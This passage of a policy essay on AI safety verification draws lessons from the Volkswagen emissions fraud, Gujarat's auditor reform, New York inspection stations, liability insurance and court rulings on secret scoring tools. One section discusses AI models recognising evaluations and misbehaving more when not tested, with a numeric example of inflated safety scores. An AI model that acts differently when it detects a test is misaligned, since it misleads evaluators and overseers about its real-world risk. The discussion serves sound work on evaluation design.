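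The engineers tested three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, in the spring of 2013 and reported the results a year later in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). They fitted each car with portable instruments and drove it over set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, and tested the two Volkswagens on rollers at the state's laboratory (ICCT, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*). On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). Both passed on the rollers. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so faulty instruments were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' road results.

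The measurements revealed a large gap but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall to update the software. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. The state and the EPA then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained why. Volkswagen's engineers admitted to using a defeat device on 3 September 2015, almost sixteen months after the university had submitted its report. A small university team had been able to find the discrepancy, but getting an explanation took a regulator with the power to keep new cars off the market. The EPA sent the company a notice of violation on 18 September. It covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen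 of Clean Air Act Violations*.

### A public test and secret software

The Volkswagen case is an awkward precedent for critics of private AI tests, because Volkswagen cheated on a public test with a product whose workings were secret. Anyone could read the test procedure and the limits, and Volkswagen's engineers knew from the published schedule exactly what their software had to recognise. A fully published AI benchmark could help a dishonest developer in the same way.

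Publishing the emissions limit did help to expose the fraud, because the university could measure emissions on the road using accepted methods and compare them with the limit. If a private company had owned the limit and kept it secret, the same readings would have meant much less. The carmaker could read the rules but could not predict when and where somebody would measure its cars. For AI, the value of that unpredictability supports changing test questions often or keeping them secret.

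Outside testers can have conflicts of interest too. Fiat Chrysler complained that a law firm suing it appeared to have commissioned the same university's later road tests of two Fiat Chrysler diesels, and that the university would not discuss its report (Automotive Testing Technology International). The company also questioned whether the road results were comparable with the official laboratory tests. It had an obvious interest in raising these doubts, but it was right that who pays the tester matters, whether that is the manufacturer or its opponents in court.

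### Road tests in Europe

European officials already knew about excess emissions. In October 2014, the ICCT (2014) published road measurements from 15 diesel cars, covering 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the European NOx limit. Most of the European data came from members of a working group that was already preparing a road test for the European Commission. The American investigation added proof that one company had caused the excess deliberately.

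The EU made the road test binding for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. At first, it allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre instead of 80. It later cut this to 1.43 times the limit, keeping a margin partly to allow for errors in the portable instruments.

Roadside sensors, which measure the exhaust of passing cars, have since recorded much lower NOx emissions from diesels approved under these rules than from earlier ones. The laboratory limit did not change, so the road test probably caused much of the drop, although lawsuits and bad publicity also gave carmakers reasons to fit better equipment. The road test still has published bounds for temperature, altitude and driving style, so a carmaker could in principle design its cars to emit more NOx outside them.

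A second reform dealt with the bodies that approve cars. Approval in one EU country lets a carmaker sell a model in all of them, which gives national authorities a reason to be lenient. Since September 2020, countries have had to test cars already on sale, and the Commission can run its own tests, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. It is hard to tell how much further these checks reduced emissions, because the road tests had already begun to cut them. Carmakers can still choose which country to apply in.

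The EPA made a simpler change. A week after the Volkswagen notice, it told all manufacturers that it would add tests to look for defeat devices, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports. It did not say what the tests would be.

### AI models that recognise evaluations

An AI model can also behave differently during a test, even if nobody intended it to. Test scenarios often contain clues that they are artificial, such as generic names or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and developers train them on tasks that resemble tests. A model could therefore learn to tell a test from real use without any engineer writing the equivalent of Volkswagen's software.

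In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given a random example of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test example as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Recognizing a test distorts a model's score only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more.

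Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of test scenarios, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 4%. If the next version recognises 90%, they will measure 1%. The new version looks four times safer, although both misbehave equally often in real use.

This makes a ban like the one on defeat devices less useful for AI. It would cover a developer that deliberately trained its model to spot tests, but not one whose model had learned to do so by itself. A regulator could instead require developers to estimate how often a model recognises each test and to report that figure next to the score.

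The nearest equivalent to a road test is to examine a model in actual use, which evaluators inside a company may be able to do. This should work for common problems, such as an agent that lies about finishing a task. It works badly for help with biological weapons, because real cases are rare and the purpose of testing is to prevent them. For risks like this, evaluators have to make their tests resemble real use as closely as they can.

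### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Volkswagen deceived regulators who were trying to measure its cars accurately. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many of the testers themselves reported false results.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state's pollution board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the board recertified auditors every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

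Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to try a different system in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
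| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | Only unannounced ones for research, late in the second year | A random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Staff from independent engineering colleges took the repeat measurements, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

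Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, while the repeat measurements found only 19% in that range. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one. The terms of the job therefore affected how firms reported, and the new system did not succeed merely by attracting more honest firms.

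Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% fall. This result is less secure than the one on honesty, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The reductions came from plants far above the limit, for which the board reserved its harshest penalties.

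The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment, higher fees or repeat measurements mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so there was no randomised comparison. Some false reporting also continued. Auditors in the new system reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and checkers to start colluding.

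Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, though both figures rest on strong assumptions. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price. An industry can therefore pay for its own audits without choosing the auditor or negotiating the fee.

India's national audit rules of 2025 follow this model only in part. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules provide for random selection and bar auditors with ties to a project. But companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).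 The government turned to private auditors because it was short of inspectors, with nearly half of the posts at state pollution boards vacant.

### Competing inspection stations in New York

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied whether competition makes testers more lenient, using data from 28 million emissions inspections at 11,423 private stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of an inspection, but most stations also sold repairs, so a loyal customer was worth far more than the fee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year.

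A station's pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile, after adjusting for the cars' age, model and mileage. Because 7% of cars failed, this means that for each extra competitor, a station passed roughly one in 80 of the cars it would otherwise have failed. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 additional passes over the four years.

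Several patterns suggest that the stations were cheating and not simply doing better repairs:

- Stations that inspected only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when other stations were nearby.
- The effect was almost three times as large for cars built before 2001, and close to zero for newer ones. A mechanic could erase a fault code and test the car before its computer had finished checking itself, and the rules allowed older cars two unfinished checks but newer ones only one.
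- New stations, which badly needed customers, responded about four times as strongly to nearby competitors as established ones.

The study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because stations choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues say that their results do not definitively show causation. They also inferred leniency from pass rates, since nobody retested the cars. Fixed prices may have made the problem worse by leaving stations fewer honest ways to compete. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that competition does not always lead to misconduct, for example if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional reaction. An AI verifier might well feel more strongly about approving a model that could kill people than a mechanic feels about passing a car with excess emissions.

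The effect appeared even though the state actively supervised the market. In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, including at least one at every station. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The threat of losing a licence may have limited cheating, but it did not remove the pressure from competitors.

### Should AI developers hire their own verifiers?

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues against letting developers choose and pay the organisations that verify them, as they typically would under the FRONTIER Act and similar proposals. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient one. Weil compares this to the position of the credit rating agencies before 2008. He thinks the problem is worse when a pass also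 protects the developer from lawsuits, because the developer then has a reason to do only what earns the pass.

The field studies support him. Gujarat is the closer parallel, since its auditors also needed government certification and risked losing it, yet they widely filed false reports. AI verifiers might face even more pressure, because they would have so few clients. If a verifier had five clients that each paid $20 million a year, losing one would cost it a fifth of its revenue, whereas a New York station that failed a car lost at most one customer among many. The verifier could also favor a client without falsifying anything, because a lenient judgment of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk can easily look honest.

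However, a few large verifiers would have more reputation to protect than small audit firms in Gujarat, and more people would be watching them. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better in concentrated markets, but add that even very concentrated American markets have not kept reporting reliable without oversight.

Defenders of licensed verifiers rely mainly on the government to keep them honest, by revoking the licences of those that are too lenient. Fathom adds in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the standard should define what counts as "safe enough" as well as how to measure it, which would give verifiers less freedom to skew their verdicts. Fathom also wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks. Supporters of verification present the alternative as worse. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI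 debate*, points out that current transparency laws leave developers to grade their own work, and likens verification to an independent crash test.

Weil replies that to catch lenient verifiers, a government would need the expertise it hired them to provide. This is partly right, but the Gujarat trial suggests that it is overstated. The trial paid other qualified people to repeat a random fifth of the readings and tied the auditors' pay to the results, so the pollution board did not have to audit every plant again. An AI regulator could likewise hire a second evaluator to repeat a random sample of each verifier's work, and the FRONTIER Act's power to order new assessments might already allow this.

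Repeat checks would be harder to interpret for AI than for smoke emissions. The concentration of particles in a chimney has a true value, so a large and consistent gap between two readings suggests that somebody cheated. But two honest AI scorers can disagree widely about the same answers, so a gap would be weak evidence about the verifier's honesty unless the second evaluator had used the verifier's own tool.

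Random assignment would also need some changes. With perhaps five developers and three verifiers, the two sides would soon know each other well. A verifier needs months to understand a developer's systems, so changing verifiers every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have high start-up costs. A regulator could, for example, assign each verifier for three years and pay it from a levy on developers, at a fee the developer has no part in setting. The field studies support this arrangement more strongly than they support licensing alone. Fathom treats the choice between one verifier and a competitive market as an open question, and the New York results are a reason not to assume that more verifiers would improve verification.

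### Insurance as an alternative

Weil would give the job to insurers. Developers would have to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance, and the insurer would assess the risk, set the premium and make coverage conditional on safety measures. An insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money when claims came in. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, and it could do both without judging which models are safe.

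He gives two precedents. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers that wanted to know which electrical equipment could cause fires. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash ratings help them price risk. LawAI, a law and AI research institute, similarly argues that insurers have an incentive to make their clients safer, because doing so lets them offer lower premiums to win customers and reduces claims on the policies they have sold.

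The proposal is weakest at handling extreme catastrophes, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, while the insurer's liability is capped at $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. A $5 million investigation that halved the risk for a year would save society $50 million but the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to pay for it. The FRONTIER Act is mainly concerned with such catastrophes.

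Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their assessments, hold them accountable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of any one developer's catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. He argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment and monitoring, also reduce extreme risks. This is plausible for a model that escapes its developer's control but less convincing for biological weapons, because an insurer could see years of low claims from a model that was dangerously helpful to a rare expert user.

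Other proposals would add layers of finance. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of cover, starting with compulsory private insurance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Both would put more capital at risk, giving more people a reason to assess the danger carefully, but somebody would still have to define the disaster and decide whether it had happened.

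Insurers may also struggle to see the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says they can't tell which models their clients run or whether the safety controls their clients describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such things. This objection is strongest for the thousands of businesses that use AI. There are only a few frontier developers, so the law could require them to give insurers access as a condition of coverage. On the lack of data, Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. Weil adds that insurers can charge more when a developer is hard to assess, which would reward openness.

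Competition could undermine insurers as it does verifiers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, explains that insurance makes clients less careful because somebody else will pay, while monitoring and risk-based premiums make them more careful. He cites critics who document insurers underpricing risk to gain market share and encouraging clients to comply superficially or hide information. Weil expects competition to push insurers towards accurate prices, at least for reasonably likely harms. Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer for the catastrophic risks of a few major developers, but doubts that the market would create one without a carefully designed mandate.

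Trout's ideal insurer would be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures. Developers owning their own assessor could recreate the original conflict of interest, but each would also help pay for its rivals' accidents, so it would want the insurer to be strict with the others. Trout would also bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, because the developer would then be assessing itself.

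An insurer would still need a measuring tool. Weil expects insurers to use capability and safety evaluations and perhaps to hire outside evaluators, who could easily use the same private benchmarks as a licensed verifier. If several insurers rented the same faulty scorer, they would all underprice the same risk. They would eventually discover the mistake from claims if the harm were frequent, as with fraud, but they might not discover it for a rare catastrophe until the catastrophe happened.

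## Court rulings on decisions made with secret tools

A lawsuit may give outsiders their first chance to examine a faulty tool. Courts in the United States and the European Union have heard disputes about secret tools in criminal sentencing, teacher dismissals, breath tests, DNA evidence and credit scoring. None of the rulings discussed here concerns a safety test of an AI model, so they are only analogies. But the people affected, like critics of private AI tests, wanted a way to find out whether the score was right.

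The main American cases depend on due process, the constitutional rule that government may not take a person's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. To decide whether a procedure is fair, judges consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, and whether another safeguard would prevent enough mistakes to justify the burden on the government.

### Scores that people could not check

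Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether someone will commit another crime. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales, and the judge mentioned this when refusing him probation. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept secret how the tool weighed its inputs, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy without that information.

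In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's claim. He could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, such as how often police had arrested him, and could argue that other evidence contradicted the score. The court was less confident about COMPAS itself, which Wisconsin had not validated on its own population. A 2007 California study had found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, though a 2010 study was more favourable. An analysis of 10,000 Florida defendants had found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, though Northpointe disputed the analysis.

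The court required any report with a COMPAS score to include a written warning to the judge about the secret weighting, the lack of a Wisconsin study and the questions about race. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2017.

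A warning requires nothing of the tool's owner and gives the judge little to work with. A judge who learns that some studies have cast doubt on a tool still doesn't know whether to treat an 8 out of 10 as an 8 or a 5. The ban on treating a score as decisive is also hard to enforce. Loomis's judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and a defendant can hardly prove otherwise. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that her colleagues had asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers, yet had refused a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. Under Connecticut's SB 5, a court would have to decide how much weight to give an AI verifier's pass, and it could face the same difficulty.

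Houston's school district relied on its secret tool more heavily. From 2011 to 2015, it rated teachers partly with EVAAS, software from the company SAS. EVAAS compares the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average. The district defined effectiveness by these scores and aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS did not show the district its code, and the district never checked the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access than a teacher would get. If the district found a mistake in one teacher's score, it would not promptly correct it, because rerunning the analysis cost money and could change every other teacher's score.

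The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge in Texas refused to throw out their claim that they had no fair way to contest being fired based on EVAAS. Unlike Loomis, the teachers could not check the information behind their scores, which depended on test results from across the state. The district's targets also made a low score close to decisive. The judge relied on a 1982 appeals court ruling about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory reported cocaine in their urine. That court found their hearings unfair because the samples no longer existed and could not be retested.

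The judge wrote that the right remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", which would not require SAS to reveal its code. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* reports that the district settled a few months later, so the claim never went to trial. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended the use of such scores to dismiss teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

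In an AI test, the model's saved answers are the equivalent of the urine samples. A second scorer can judge them again unless the verifier has deleted them. In that case the developer cannot have the answers rescored, just as the controllers could not have their samples retested.

The teachers also argued that EVAAS was so biased and unstable that using it was irrational. The judge rejected this because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" as long as they bear some rational relation to a legitimate goal. The teachers therefore had a good claim to check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly, but no right to a measure that captured good teaching. Similarly, an AI developer might persuade a court that a scorer had a bug, but would find it much harder to win by arguing that a benchmark lacked construct validity.

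### What inspection found

In New Jersey, a breath test over the legal limit is enough to convict a driver. Twenty defendants challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester whose maker, Draeger, at first refused to show them its source code. The state supreme court appointed a retired judge to examine the evidence. He had to rely on tests with samples of known alcohol content, and he found the machine reliable. Once Draeger joined the case, the court ordered an inspection of the code because people's liberty was at stake, though it saw force in the judge's approach, since a machine that consistently gives the right answer might seem to need no further examination.

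In *State v. Chun* (2007), the New Jersey Supreme Court gave the defendants seven days to name an independent software firm. Draeger could object, and the retired judge would choose the firm if the two sides couldn't agree. The firm had 90 days to report, and the defendants had to pay for it.

As Justice Hoens explains in *State v. Jane H. Chun* (2008), the inspection exposed an error that tests with known samples could easily have missed. The machine measures each breath in two ways, with infrared light and with a chemical cell. If the readings from the first two breaths are too far apart, it requires a third breath, which makes six readings. The programmer had left room for only four, so when the chemical reading from the second breath was the lowest of the six, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

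For example, a driver's infrared and chemical readings might be 0.095 and 0.096 on the first breath, 0.081 and 0.079 on the second, and 0.082 and 0.083 on the third. The correct result is the lowest reading, 0.079, which the machine truncates to 0.07. With the error, the machine starts from 0.081 and reports 0.08, the legal limit. Perhaps 5% of drivers would normally have needed a third breath, but fewer did because the state had doubled the permitted gap between readings. The court rejected this change.

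Draeger's own expert identified the error, and its programmer admitted having made it. The defendants' expert alleged thousands more, but the court dismissed most of these as matters of style. It held that the machine was reliable if certain conditions were met. The state had to recalculate every result that involved three breaths. In future, each printed report had to show the software version, only the manufacturer could change the code, and the state had to give specific public notice of every revision. Conditions like these would have prevented most of the confusion over Perspective API's unannounced updates, and Google could have met them easily.

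The machine's reliability came into question again after the court approved it. In 2018, the court found that results were unreliable if the person calibrating the machine had skipped a check with a properly certified thermometer, which put more than 20,000 tests in doubt. The order in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* records that the state had to return to court over a replacement when Draeger discontinued the 7110. An AI verifier's scorer would probably change much more often than a breath tester, so a regulator that approved a scorer would have to decide which changes require a new review.

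The New Jersey Appellate Division extended the right of inspection to DNA software in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors had charged Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. The samples from a revolver were unsuitable for ordinary DNA analysis, so the prosecution sent the data to Cybergenetics. The company's program, TrueAllele, calculates how much better a sample fits the theory that a suspect contributed to it than the theory that an unrelated person did.

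Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code before the trial judge decided whether the jury could hear this evidence. Cybergenetics' co-founder replied that the program had about 170,000 lines and that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. The company offered a viewing under video surveillance, allowing only handwritten notes and imposing an automatic fine of $1 million for any breach. The defence expert objected that he could not review the program properly without running it. The trial judge sided with the prosecution.

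The appeal judges reversed that decision. A defendant who shows a particular need for the code may have an expert examine it under a protective order, which limits the use of secret material to the case and lets the court punish leaks. The right also covers bug reports and records of changes. In deciding whether to grant access, a judge should consider the expert evidence for the request, how specific the request is, how to protect the company, and anything else particular to the case.

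Cybergenetics had cited more than thirty validation studies and publications. But Upturn, an advocacy group, pointed out that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than every validation study cited. The judges also described a program that New York City's medical examiner had developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. When a federal judge allowed experts to inspect its code, they found that it did not carry out the method its validation studies had tested, and the city stopped using it. Secrecy had hidden the fault even though a public body owned the program.

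The judges also wrote that inspection had revealed misleading errors in STRmix, a rival DNA program, but STRmix (2021) published a rebuttal of comments about its software in the case. Inspection doesn't always lead a court to reject a tool. In March 2025, the judge in *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* refused to exclude evidence from two numbered versions of STRmix (Lemieux, 2025).

New York's highest court reached a different result on TrueAllele. In *People v Wakefield*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) upheld the use of its evidence in a murder case, although the defence had never received the source code (Russell and Mann, 2022, *Disclosure of Software Source Code Not Required*). A concurring opinion suggested that a protective order might be available in a future case (New York Appellate Digest, 2022). A defendant's chance of inspecting the same program therefore depends on the state.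 An AI developer could face the same problem if states license verifiers separately.

### Credit scores under European law

European courts have applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to secret credit scores. The regulation generally forbids fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and where it allows exceptions, it requires safeguards such as human review.

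The first dispute was about who had made the decision. A bank turned down a loan applicant because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain its method and erase data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as observing that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation, and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated. According to Michalsons,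 the court sent the case back to Germany to settle whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

AI verification could leave a similar gap if an official relies on a verifier's finding and each regards the other as responsible. By the CJEU's reasoning, the verifier is making the decision if officials almost never depart from its finding. But the GDPR protects people, not companies, so a developer could not use it to challenge a test of its model.

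The second dispute was about trade secrets. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, how it had used her data to reach the result. It might do this by telling her how different data would have changed the result, but handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

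If a firm claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see (A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*). datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* emphasises that a trade secret doesn't automatically defeat the right to an explanation. This confidential review protects the owner well, but an official reading the material alone may miss a mistake. New Jersey's judges learned of the breath tester's error because software experts had read the code and argued about it in front of them.

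### Private standards that become law

The CJEU went further in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P, March 2024). Two nonprofits had asked the European Commission for four technical standards, mostly on toy safety, written by a private standards organisation. The Commission refused to release them, to protect the organisation's commercial interests. EU law presumes that products meeting such "harmonised standards" comply with the corresponding legal requirements. The court held that the standards are therefore part of EU law and that the public's interest in reading them prevails. It annulled the refusal without deciding whether the standards could be copyrighted.

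In the United States, disputes over private standards in law have mostly been about copyright. Peter Veeck posted the building codes of two Texas towns online. The towns had adopted a private organisation's model code. In 2002, a federal appeals court ruled that the organisation couldn't stop him, because the code had become the towns' law. In 2023, another federal appeals court ruled that fair use, an exception to copyright, allowed Public.Resource.Org to post private standards that federal rules incorporate.

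These rulings offer limited help with a secret AI test. In the American cases, the defendants already had copies, and the courts decided only whether they could share them. The Commission had to release only documents it already held. The rulings also might not cover a benchmark that everyone uses but no law names. A tool could therefore escape scrutiny as long as it remained a de facto standard, even if it affected developers as much as a formal one.

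### Which solution suits an AI test

The courts' solutions differ mainly in who gets to examine the tool.

| Solution | Example | Who examines the tool | Main weakness for an AI safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about the score's limits | Loomis | Nobody | Finds no errors |
| Ending the tool's use | Houston | Nobody | The regulator may have no replacement |
| Inspection under a protective order | Chun, Pickett | Experts for the affected party | Slow and expensive |
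| Disclosure to an authority or court | Dun & Bradstreet | Officials or judges | They may miss technical errors |
| Publication | Public.Resource.Org | Everyone | Developers can train on the questions |

Inspection under a protective order looks like the best fit for a scorer, because it is the only one of these solutions that lets experts with a reason to find errors examine the tool while keeping it from competitors. A regulator could combine this with publishing the instructions and threshold, which reveal much less than the questions do.

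The order would have to let the experts run the scorer on answers they choose, because reading the code of an LLM judge would reveal little. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like a program.

Delay is a bigger problem. New Jersey's supreme court took up the breath-test case in December 2005 and decided it in March 2008, and an AI benchmark could become obsolete in that much time. A regulator could avoid much of the delay by making inspection terms a condition of a verifier's licence, so that the parties don't have to negotiate them during a dispute.

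### Who could challenge an AI safety test

To sue in an American federal court, a person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. State courts have their own rules.

**A developer refused approval** could usually show easily that it has the right to sue, because it would lose sales. It might not have to wait for the refusal, since the judge in the Houston case held that a realistic threat of dismissal was enough for teachers seeking a court order rather than damages. But the due process guarantee restrains only government, so the developer would need an official decision to challenge, such as a suspension under the FRONTIER Act. If a private verifier gave it a bad report, it would probably have to rely on its contract or complain to the regulator.

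If the government wrote a secret benchmark into a regulation, developers could also cite *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). In that case, a federal appeals court sent pollution limits for new cement plants back to the EPA, largely because manufacturers had not received the test results and procedures behind the limits in time to comment on them. The case might be the best American precedent for requiring a regulator to disclose a test, though it applies to writing regulations, not to decisions about a single model.

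A competitor might object that a lenient test had let a rival sell a dangerous model. In 1970, the US Supreme Court allowed data-processing companies to challenge an official ruling that let banks compete with them, so lost business can be enough to bring a challenge. The competitor would still have to show that it lost customers because of the approval, not because the rival's product was better. If the rival advertised a misleading safety score, a false advertising claim might be simpler, and the court could order disclosure of the test as evidence.

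**An injured member of the public** would have standing but would face other obstacles. The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from most claims by injured people, so the person would normally sue the developer. If the developer argued in its defence that it had passed the verifier's test, the person could ask to inspect the test, much as Pickett did. Pickett's right came from criminal law, where a defendant's liberty is at stake, but judges in civil cases also use protective orders to let the parties see each other's trade secrets.

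People who haven't yet suffered harm would have the most trouble suing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims only from the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses. In 2024, the Court unanimously held that doctors who opposed abortion could not challenge the relaxation of safety rules for an abortion drug that they neither prescribed nor used. It added that an organisation can't gain standing to sue by spending money to oppose a policy. A research group that believed a regulator had approved a bad AI benchmark would probably meet the same objection. Europeans, by contrast, don't have to show an injury to request documents that EU institutions hold.

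Before a catastrophe, the developer is the party most likely to get into court, and its challenges could bias a score even if each one were justified. Suppose a scorer classifies 1,000 answers, of which 100 are unsafe. It misses 20 of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 20 safe ones, so it reports an unsafe rate of 10%, which is correct. If the developer gets the 20 false alarms removed but the misses remain, the reported rate falls to 8% and becomes less accurate. A legislature could reduce this bias by letting a state attorney general, or an office that acts for the public, demand inspection of a verifier's tool before anyone is hurt.

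## Open and partly open tools that could serve as references

Court-ordered inspection is available only after a dispute arises, and only to people who can get into court. A regulator could prevent many disputes by providing a reference tool, documented and versioned, that anyone can use to check a private one. But making the tool open enough to check may also make it easier to cheat on, and some of its questions may be too dangerous to publish.

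### Why evaluators keep questions secret

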